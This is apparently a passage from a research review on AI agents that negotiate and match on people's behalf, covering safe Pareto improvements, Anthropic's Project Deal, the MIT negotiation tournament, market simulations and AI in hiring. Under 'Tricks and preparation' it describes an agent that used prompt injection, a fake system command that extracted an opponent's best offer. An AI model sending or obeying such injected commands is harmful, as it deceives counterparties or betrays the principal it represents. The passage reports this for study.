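A mediator that offers an even split has another problem in Chicken. If each principal expects the other to give way, each expects 8 and will turn down 5, even though they can't both be right. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a way around this. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does so however the agents would otherwise have played, so the principals don't need to agree on what would have happened.

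In the paper's opening example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and war follows if both insist on having it. Each principal trusts its own agent's skill. The principals jointly tell their agents to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do. The difficulty is making conflict less damaging without making it more likely.

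Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which would give Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing, but Player 2 would never choose this because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. Before playing, both commit to treating their moves as symbols for other actions. If Player 1 "dares" and Player 2 "swerves", for example, Player 2 actually concedes and Player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 to Player 2. If both "dare", they draw lots to decide whether they actually crash or both swerve.

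| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 on average |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 (dares) and 1 | 5 (dares) and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

No payoff is lower under the agreement than before. In the original game, a player gains 2 by daring rather than swerving if the other player swerves, and loses 10 if the other dares. The agreement halves these amounts to 1 and 5, so the players have no reason to play differently.

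Making a crash less harmful would not be safe on its own. If the loss from a crash fell from 9 to 2 and nothing else changed, daring against another player who dares would be only 3 worse than not daring. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the chance that a player dares would rise from one in six to two in five, and each player's average payoff would fall from about 2.7 to 2.2.

The agreement in the table works because conceding creates value that the players would otherwise never use. Principals dividing a fixed gain of 10 have no such unused value, because every deal already uses the full 10. If they improved only the outcome in which both agents are tough, they would encourage toughness.

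For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a financial contract to an outsider. In the version of the first game where two tough agents reach a deal one time in five, the principals agree that whenever both agents are tough, they will make the deal anyway, keep 1 each and give the outsider the other 8. Being tough against a tough agent is no more attractive than before, so the agents don't change how they bargain. If both are tough 56% of the time, the outsider can expect 4.5 on average and can pay the principals nearly that much in advance. The principals then get almost the full 10 in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that contracts with outsiders make safe improvements possible in almost any game whose total payoff varies between outcomes. But the outsider runs the risk that the principals will take the money and then secretly agree to send soft agents.

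*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends this idea to agents whose programs can respond to each other. It describes programs that "renegotiate". When their default behaviour would lead to a bad outcome for both, each program switches to a better one, provided the other does too. A platform could use the same reasoning to choose its rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that a third party who decides which game two other people will play can sometimes identify the better game without knowing how they would play either.

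Finding a safe improvement may be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under some assumptions the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for the kinds of agreement they study.

### What the agreements need

| Remedy | What someone must be able to see | What must be binding | Whom the principals must trust |
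|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a tool | Which tools the agents use | The ban | The platform or regulator |
| Charge or bonus | How each principal designs its agent | The promise to charge or pay | Whoever sets the payments |
| Coin toss | Each principal's own recommendation | Nothing | Whoever tosses the coin |
| Handing choices to a mediator | Who has signed up | The transfer of the choice | The mediator |
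| Safe Pareto improvement | The new instructions, or whether each side kept to them | Both sides' commitments | Whoever enforces them |
| Contract with an outsider | How the agents bargained | The deal and the payments | The outsider, who must also trust them |

Making instructions visible doesn't always help. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that AI systems able to inspect each other's code could verify cooperative commitments, but that aggressive commitments would also become more credible and so more tempting. Schelling's buyer needs the other side to see his commitment as much as a cooperative bargainer does. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards, so principals don't have to let others inspect their agents before bargaining. Most job applicants and employers can't do even this,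 because they never negotiate over how to use AI.

### The case for cheap bargaining

AI agents could also help people reach agreements that nobody bothers to seek today. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining took little time or money. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity.

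In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent sees a "clean air fee" for entering a street where a child has asthma, and compares it with the cost of another route. Suppose the detour costs 3. If the fumes would cause harm worth 2, the truck pays the residents between 2 and 3 and drives through. If the harm would be worth 5, it takes the detour. A ban on trucks would waste 1 in the first case, and having no rule would waste 2 in the second. Agents might be able to negotiate over every truck, which people can't do.

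When a building project needs every homeowner's consent, one owner can demand an absurd price. Krier suggests that the owners' agents combine their private minimum prices into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. He claims that nobody would then gain by exaggerating. But if everyone must accept, the common price has to cover the highest minimum, so the owner who names that minimum can raise it and gain if the developer still agrees. Krier also proposes taxing each owner on the price they claim, which deals with this more directly because exaggerating then costs money.

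Krier accepts that easy bargaining doesn't settle whether the truck's operator must pay the residents or the residents must pay the operator to keep the truck away. He leaves that question to the law and democratic politics, and wants courts to enforce the agents' contracts.

A reader objects in a comment below the essay that some transaction costs are useful signals, and gives AI-written résumés as an example. This objection matters more for hiring than for the truck, because an employer still has to find out which applicants are able, while the residents already know that they dislike fumes and need only an easy way to agree on a price.

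Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help most where sellers profit from confusion. People often choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and a patient agent could compare every option. An agent could also ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing that the applicant cares about it, if both sides have agreed that agents will ask every legally permitted question. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) adds that automation makes it worthwhile to negotiate with suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a person's time. Any systematic mistake in the agent then affects all those contracts.

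Shahidi and colleagues set these gains against congestion and price obfuscation, in which sellers deliberately make prices hard to compare. Sellers facing better shopping agents have more reason to hide fees or complicate their offers. Internet shopping didn't eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to. When products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and sellers can charge more for it.

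### Whose agent, and how good

The gains also depend on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users. A personal agent can compare several platforms and carry its user's preferences between them, but a platform may slow or block it. A platform's agent is easier to use and has access to better data, but it may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most and make it harder for them to leave.

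In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published comment on their work, Rothschild predicts that consumers will end up with their own assistants that deal directly with businesses' agents. He thinks today's agents that click through websites like a person are unsustainable, because businesses already restrict them. A chatbot on a company's site, meanwhile, serves the company. He expects large platforms to keep much of the gain and slow innovation if they prevent outside agents from communicating with those inside. He also argues that researchers too often compare agents with a perfect decision-maker rather than with what people would have managed themselves.

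A platform that supplies agents to both sides can see the agents' instructions and enforce commitments between them, so it could carry out most of the remedies in the last table. It could also decide who gets the better deal. A buyer who uses a personal agent avoids that risk, but the dealer can't easily verify what that agent has promised.

Personal agents won't be equally good either. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between gaps in whether people have an agent at all, how capable it is, and how many they can run. These gaps compound, since a company with many strong agents has an advantage in both capability and number over a person with one weak agent. Sharp and colleagues also describe ways agents could reduce inequality, such as filling in forms for people who now miss out on benefits. If extra capability matters less and less for everyday tasks,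 a cheap agent may be good enough for many of them. The next section covers experiments that measure what a stronger agent gains in bargaining.

They raise the idea of "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to a certain level of AI assistance, and of a legal duty for such agents to act only in the user's interest. Krier similarly suggests vouchers to pay for agents. Whether this raises welfare depends on what the agents do. If an agent helps someone claim a benefit they are owed, or find a better phone contract, wider access does good even if no one else agrees to anything. In the game at the start of this section, giving a tough agent to the side that lacks one raises that side's expected gain only from 2 to 2.5 and lowers the other side's from 8 to 2.5, because half the deals are lost. For each side to get 5, equal access would have to be combined with one of the agreements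 above.

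## Experiments with AI agents that bargain and look for matches

The bargaining games in the previous section used made-up payoffs. Since 2025, several research groups have let AI agents bargain with each other, mostly in simulations and once over people's actual belongings.

A better price for one side is again a transfer, while lost deals, unwanted purchases, congestion and spending that cancels out reduce welfare.

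### A second-hand market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market that the AI company ran for 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals on the office messaging system without checking with anyone. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

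Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know the models differed. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, it could separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a keener or more experienced trader.

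When the same item sold more than once, sellers with Opus as their agent got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are fairly large, since the median price was $12 and the average about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

One side's gain is the other's loss, so the gains nearly cancel out when both sides have them. By these estimates, if the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. Yet each has a reason to switch whatever the other does, as in the example of two applicants and one job. Each would find it worth paying $2 more per deal for Opus. If both did, they would spend $4 more between them and the price would barely change.

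The stronger model may also have created some value, since participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku in the mixed markets. Welfare probably rose if those trades would not have happened otherwise, but if Opus agents simply reached the good offers first, other participants lost them. The totals do not clearly show extra trade. The real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across all four runs, while the other three runs averaged 199.

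Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners. It assigned the models at random but couldn't randomize which trades took place.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their worse prices. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, deals by Opus agents were rated 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who don't know they are getting worse prices have little reason to pay for a better agent, which could slow an escalation but also let the transfers continue for a long time.

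Some agents bought the wrong thing. One participant arrived to find that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If a second snowboard is worth less to him than to the seller, the trade left the two of them worse off overall, even if the price was good. Asking him to approve the purchase would have prevented it, but would have taken some of the attention that delegation is supposed to save. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for a service like this.

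The participants were colleagues who volunteered, the goods were cheap, and Anthropic gave everyone money to spend. A car dealer with thousands of dollars at stake would have more reason to tune its agent and to look for weaknesses in the buyer's agent. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### What a weaker agent costs

The only evidence on larger purchases comes from simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected retail prices for 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate what each cost the seller. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and the cost. The agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. For 50 randomly chosen products, the researchers tested five budgets, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the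 retail price. Nine models negotiated against one another, each as both buyer and seller.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weak agent costs its user by running DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as a benchmark, then replacing one side with a weaker model. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models accepted 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the sale price, and the effect on profit can be much larger. If a dealer pays $25,000 for a car and would normally sell it for $30,000, a 14% lower price removes $4,200 of the $5,000 margin.

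The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing, so it measures transfers but not lost sales. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the homes dominate the result.

The model o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on completed sales but made too few to earn much in total. GPT-3.5 sold often, but at low prices. GPT-4.1 did best by combining good margins with a reasonable number of sales, earning 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. A seller's agent that holds out for a better price can therefore cost its principal money, as well as deprive the buyer of a deal.

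But a failed negotiation isn't always a loss. Suppose a car is worth $20,000 to the buyer and costs the dealer $25,000. No price suits both, so the agents should give up. If they agree on $22,000 anyway, the buyer loses $2,000 and the dealer loses $3,000. Weak models made such mistakes fairly often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. Both rates were under 3% for the six models that best avoided these mistakes, though even that is high for a purchase as large as a house.

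Other mistakes only shifted money from buyers to sellers. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and the seller then raised the price towards it, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Zhu and colleagues infer that a tight budget makes an agent bargain harder, but part of the difference is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it.

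The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. These figures suggest that businesses have more reason than consumers to buy a better agent. In Project Deal, the advantage of a better model was about the same for buyers and sellers, perhaps because ordinary people were on both sides.

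Studies differ on whether better models bargain better. When Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of the same Qwen model, the larger ones generally got better deals in both roles. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found no improvement with better models. The models tended to start from extreme positions and adjusted little to their leverage. *PieArena* (2026), which tests newer models in live negotiations, reports that the best now perform at the level of MBA students.

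The results may conflict less than they appear to, because a model can bargain poorly by human standards and still beat a weaker model. The inequality between users that Sharp and colleagues worry about depends on how well the users' models bargain relative to each other.

### Whether toughness pays

The largest test of bargaining styles is a tournament that MIT researchers organised in 2025 (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. After seeing their results, 197 contestants entered an agent in the final round, which covered the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in its round, for a total of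 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain if each conceded on the issues it cared less about. In the price negotiations, every dollar one side gained came from the other.

A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and concern for the other side's needs, and separately for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. The same instructions could score high on both. The table shows what the researchers' estimates imply for an agent whose instructions score 50 points higher on one of these scales. "Unclear" means the effect was not statistically significant.

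| Negotiation | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chair | +$3 | Unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | Unclear | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | Unclear | Unclear |

For comparison, agents gained $37 on average in the table negotiation and $28 in the chair negotiation, and earned 1,634 and 1,900 points in the contracts.

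Warm agents completed more deals, so they did better overall in all four negotiations, even though they did worse per completed deal in three of them. For example, an agent that gains $50 per deal and closes 75% of its negotiations averages $37.50 per negotiation, while one that gains $47 and closes 85% averages about $40.

Dominance clearly raised an agent's average gain only in the chair negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute its weak results in the other three to negotiations that ended without a deal, but the evidence for this is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations ended without a deal more often, but the dominance score had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four negotiations.

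Failed deals were the main source of waste. In the employment negotiation, two agents earned a combined total of about 4,290 points if they agreed and 1,000 if they didn't. Since 31% of the negotiations failed, the average pair lost about 1,020 points, or nearly a quarter of what a deal would have given them. In the rental negotiation, 37% failed, and the average pair lost about 30% of the value of a deal. The combined total hardly varied among completed deals, so any extra points one agent got came mostly from the other.

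These results are more encouraging than the game in which both principals send tough agents. If warmth benefits the individual as well as the pair, nobody needs a mediator to encourage it. But a warm agent can still bargain hard. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called "Therapist 2.0", instructed to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics, often drove others away.

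Among the 157 contestants who entered both rounds, agents instead became less warm and more dominant after their designers saw how they had done against the others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused this. Contestants may also have focused on the terms of completed deals, where warmth looks like a weakness, and paid less attention to the deals they lost. People can thus escalate by making their agents tougher even when it doesn't help them.

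The finding about warmth supports only cautious conclusions. Contestants chose their own instructions, and those who thought of being friendly may also have written better instructions in other ways. The two scores together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained. Each negotiation was a single encounter, and all the agents used the same small model, which is now well out of date.

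In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh also reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautioned that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, an applicant who needs a job might put up with a cold recruiter.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several large language models and some specially built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The statistical programs made aggressive offers that others often rejected, but they still gained the most. The language models and people gained about the same amount. These games had several players and continued over time, so a rejected offer may have done little harm. A rejection does more harm when it ends the only negotiation, as it could in the MIT tournament.

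In Project Deal, Anthropic found no clear effect from telling agents to negotiate hard. Some employees gave their agents this instruction, while others wanted them to be nice to colleagues. Items from the aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more on average. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of roughly $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more or less likely to sell. With only 69 participants, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic mentions earlier research by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' performance.

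### Tricks and preparation

One of the best agents at gaining value in the MIT tournament, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, hiding instructions to another AI in an ordinary message. It sent its opponent a fake system command to list three offers, from the opponent's opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that they would stay hidden. Whenever the opponent later proposed less favorable terms than the best offer it had listed, the agent replied, "How am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated the experience poorly, and the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

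Money that an agent gains this way comes from the other side, but defending against it can leave people worse off overall. Developers have to put effort into making agents resistant, and an agent that refuses to reveal anything may miss trades that would help both sides. In the contract negotiations, asking questions was associated with reaching more deals and creating more value.

Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", followed instructions to work out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations also reasoned in advance and hid its reasoning from opponents. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value that it and its opponents created, and left the second-best impression of all the agents. Some spending on better agents can therefore benefit both sides. Many newer models reason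 before answering without special instructions, so this advantage may already be common.

### What happens when everyone has an agent

In all these negotiations, someone was available to reply. That may no longer be true when agents can contact many people at almost no cost.

In Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the economist Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan simulated a market in which customers look for contractors. Each customer has hidden preferences over six attributes, represented by weights that add up to 1. The value of a match is the contractor's scores on those attributes, summed using the customer's weights, minus the cost of searching. A match forms only if it is good enough for both sides.

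AI's first benefit is helping the platform learn what customers want. Suppose a customer gives style a weight of 0.8 and price a weight of 0.2, but the platform's form asks only about price. Contractor A scores 0.9 on price and 0.2 on style, while Contractor B scores 0.5 on price and 0.9 on style. The platform recommends A, even though A is worth 0.34 to this customer and B is worth 0.82. If the customer can describe the job in a few sentences and a language model turns them into weights, the platform can recommend B. In the simulation, such descriptions consistently improved matches. Most of the improvement came from the model's ability to interpret messy text, and follow-up questions added little.

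Imas and Krishnan then compared two ways of using this information. Customers could message contractors one after another until they found a match, or the platform could work out a shortlist and match people centrally. Central matching needs fewer messages, so it does better when each message takes a lot of attention. Letting customers search can do better when messages take little attention or when preferences are hard to put into words.

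Congestion set in when every customer had an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

A shortage of time to reply can't fully explain these figures. Suppose contractors originally received 100 requests and answered 48. If they still answered 48 out of 500, the response rate would be almost 10%. At a 2% response rate they would answer only 10, so the extra requests reduce the number of replies as well as the rate. This could happen if contractors spent most of their time sorting through messages. It would be less likely if they could ignore the excess, or had their own agents to pick out promising requests.

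The welfare figure also depends on how much attention each message takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market produces matches worth 100 and needs 100 messages, each of which takes attention worth 0.2. Net welfare is 80. If agents send 500 messages and produce the same matches, it falls to zero. If each message takes attention worth only 0.02, the same increase in messages lowers net welfare from 98 to 90. The 88% fall therefore shows how bad congestion can get, but it is a poor forecast for any particular market. The benefit of better descriptions looks more robust, since it remained when Imas and Krishnan made customers moderately unsure of what they wanted.

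Their remedy was to add money and an exchange, so that agents could show through prices how strongly they wanted something. If 100 customers each negotiate with 100 contractors, there are 10,000 conversations, and that number grows with the square of the market's size. When participants only respond to prices, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of participants. Adding money and the exchange restored most of the lost welfare in the simulation.

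The payments are transfers, and the gain comes from avoiding wasted messages. But a customer may bid high because they are rich rather than because they are in great need. Prices are even less useful where people care whom they are matched with. Imas and Krishnan point out that nobody can buy a spouse or an employer, because the other side has to choose them too. Charging people to send email relies on a similar idea and has its own problems.

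Two other studies they describe suggest when an agent is worth sending. Manning, Rusak and Horton asked people to write a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then rank between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, people's own choices became less reliable, while rankings that an AI made from their descriptions held up better. The AI's advantage was larger in crowded markets. But Annie Liang shows in a theoretical paper that when personalities are complex enough, meeting just two people in person is better than searching among an unlimited number of AI representations of people, because the representations contain too many errors. In dating, large numbers of messages between agents might therefore cause congestion and bring little benefit.

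The economics blog Knowledge Problem suggests that trust, like attention, could become scarce. If one agent makes a bad mistake, people may become less willing to use any agent. This seems plausible, but the simulation measured congestion and did not model trust.

### Too many options for the buyer's agent

Having many options can also cause problems for the agent that is searching. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants. A customer's agent had to find a business with the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

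When the search tool returned the three best matches, some models came very close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with a more ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. Talking to the businesses' agents therefore gave them useful information.

When the researchers lengthened the list of search results from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with little time to reason, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All the models favoured the first offer they received, so strongly that a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

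If real shopping agents behaved like this, businesses would have good reason to compete on speed. They could all spend more on faster agents without serving anyone better. The customer's agent might simply avoid this by waiting until a deadline and then comparing all the offers. Bansal and colleagues think the harm from longer lists may come from the agents' limits and the study's design choices, so it needn't occur in every agent market.

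Their measure of consumer welfare also combines transfers to restaurants with value that nobody receives. Suppose a suitable meal is worth $20 to a customer. If the agent pays $12 when another restaurant offers the same meal for $9, the customer loses $3 and the restaurant that made the sale gains it. If the agent pays $9 for a meal without the required dish, the meal is worth nothing to the customer in this model, and the $20 of value from a suitable meal is lost. Both mistakes reduce consumer welfare, but only the second necessarily makes the market as a whole worse off.

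### Other simulated markets

Higher prices reduce welfare, the total gain to buyers and sellers, only if they stop people from buying. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studied agents that set prices for competing firms. In one market the firms sold identical products, and welfare was 260 per period at every price the agents reached. Buyers kept between 0% and 96% of this, depending on which agents competed, and the firms got the rest. In another market the products differed, and higher prices also changed welfare. For example, if a product costs 4 to make and is worth 7 to someone, a price of 8 prevents a sale that would have created a gain of 3.

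Agents can also change both the total gain and how it is split. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an older experiment with human subjects on markets such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In one version of the original, 73% of consumers traded, and average profit per period was 2.36 for sellers and 1.21 for consumers. With one of the AI set-ups, every consumer traded, consumers made 6.23 and sellers lost 0.82. Of the consumers' gain of about 5, a little over 3 came from sellers and the rest was new value. Real sellers wouldn't stay in business on those terms. With a different AI set-up, the results were close to those of the human subjects.

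Such sensitivity makes it risky to base rules on a single simulation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) examined rules that seemed to protect buyers in a simulated market and found that much of their success depended on how the researchers had built the agents. In further tests with scripted sellers, the rules raised welfare only when sellers could destroy value in a particular way. Otherwise, the rules could merely redistribute money or even reduce total welfare. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that Liu, Shang and Jin also found that well-meant rules can make an agent market work less well.

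A newer simulation, *BazaarBench* (2026), is better suited to questions about escalation. In it, 100 agents buy and sell goods for 30 simulated days, all using one model, such as GPT-5.5. The researchers then give 20 of the agents a different model while the other 80 keep the old one, along with their belongings and trading histories. This lets them check whether the 20 gain at the expense of the 80. Repeating the simulation with more agents upgraded each time would show whether the early adopters' advantage disappears, and whether the market as a whole has gained anything by then.

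## Experiments with AI-written applications and AI screening

The evidence from hiring is firmer than the evidence from these simulated markets, because several research groups have run randomised trials with professional recruiters and, in some cases, real vacancies. Most of these trials give either applicants a writing tool or an employer an AI interviewer, while the other side carries on as before.

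### Better letters, but no clear gain in interviews

*Labor market signals* reports on a cover-letter contest held in spring 2024 for students at two Dutch universities. The 137 participants were in their last semester and looking for work. Each had an hour to write to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo about an entry-level job. The best three letters won cash prizes, and the company might contact students afterward. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version, after a ten-minute lesson in prompting. The others couldn't open it, although 18% tried. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing that some students had ChatGPT.

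ChatGPT raised the letters' average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a median letter to about the 59th percentile. The weakest letters gained most, and the clearest improvements were in the opening and closing paragraphs. But recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the applicants who used it. They cared most about the letter's clarity and how well it explained the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on either, although almost three-quarters of its users had asked it for help with the motivation section. Letters written with ChatGPT had over a third fewer language errors, but their longer words made them harder to read.

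The trial is too small to show that AI makes no difference to interviews. Without ChatGPT, recruiters rated an interview as likely in 28% of their assessments. Given the reported margin of error, the true figure with ChatGPT could be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. Recruiters also gave these ratings on a five-point scale, and a high rating did not automatically lead to an invitation.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five letters from a set of 12, half of them written with ChatGPT. Some recruiters learned only that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and when they tried to pick those out, they were right 49% of the time. Others learned which letters ChatGPT had helped with. These recruiters didn't give the AI-assisted letters lower grades, but they were more willing to interview the people who had written without help.

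Suspicion of AI use may hurt applicants who write well unaided more than certainty about who used it. Recruiters who knew only that some letters involved ChatGPT were less willing than recruiters who knew nothing about it to interview the applicants who wrote the best unaided letters. This penalty disappeared among recruiters who knew for certain who had written unaided. The evidence is weak because it rests on only two letters, but it fits the idea of pooling, in which honest writers lose credit because others can imitate them. Asking applicants to disclose their use of AI would help only if they told the truth, since recruiters can't tell who used it.

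### When writing help improves hiring

Wiles and colleagues (2025) found that writing help made job seekers more likely to be hired. According to *Labor market signals*, the researchers gave randomly chosen job seekers on a freelance platform a tool that suggested corrections to text they had already written. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* reports 8% more hires and 10% higher wages, though it describes the tool as a chatbot. The trial took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, when employers had little reason to doubt that applicants wrote their own résumés.

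The applicants also differed. Most of the freelancers came from countries where English isn't the main language, and those without the tool made errors at nearly three times the rate of the Dutch students. Their résumés were only about 70 words long, so correcting them made it easier to see what work they had done. Whether a correction helps the employer depends on the job, because bad spelling is mostly a distraction when hiring a programmer but is evidence of how well a copywriter writes.

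*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* generalizes this with a model in which the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI, and chance. Suppose that without AI an expert's pitch scores 7 and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds 1 to the expert's score and 3 to the novice's, both reach 8 and the reader can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from 2 to 4.

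To see which happens in practice, the researchers recruited 343 people online in 2023. Some wrote pitches for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others pitched new businesses in retail and education. Each had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote about both, first unaided and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

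ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The simplest measure, the average squared error, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance. Even without AI, the evaluators did worse than if they had answered "50%" every time, which would have given an average squared error of 0.25 because half the writers were experts. Across the whole experiment, evaluators gave odds above 60% to 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the novices'. If readers can learn this little from short pitches written without AI, then AI can't remove much information.

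The effect also depended on whether the writers came from English-speaking countries. Among those who did, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and on one measure evaluators' errors rose by almost a fifth. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and errors on that measure fell by about a sixth. A second measure showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people working in a second language need to know a field's vocabulary to get a good pitch out of ChatGPT.

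Evaluators said they would pay roughly $37 for better evidence, such as a background check, and about $2 more when writers had ChatGPT. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that employers will pay more for other evidence when they trust letters less.

### AI as the interviewer

An AI interview is one way to get better evidence. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested it with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the trial covered 70,884 applications to 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screen, the researchers randomly gave applicants a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test.

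AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days than interviews by humans, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had not expected this. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that the comparison covers 53,660 applications.

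Suppose human interviews lead to 100 people starting work, of whom 80 stay for a month. By these estimates, AI interviews with the same number of applicants lead to 118 people starting and about 94 staying. The share who stay is nearly the same, although one might expect it to fall when recruiters hire more of the same applicants. The AI therefore helped recruiters find more people worth hiring.

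Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the benefit to consistency. Recruiters interview in different ways, so two applicants' interviews may differ partly because of who conducted them. An AI agent can adapt its questions to each applicant and still collect comparable information.

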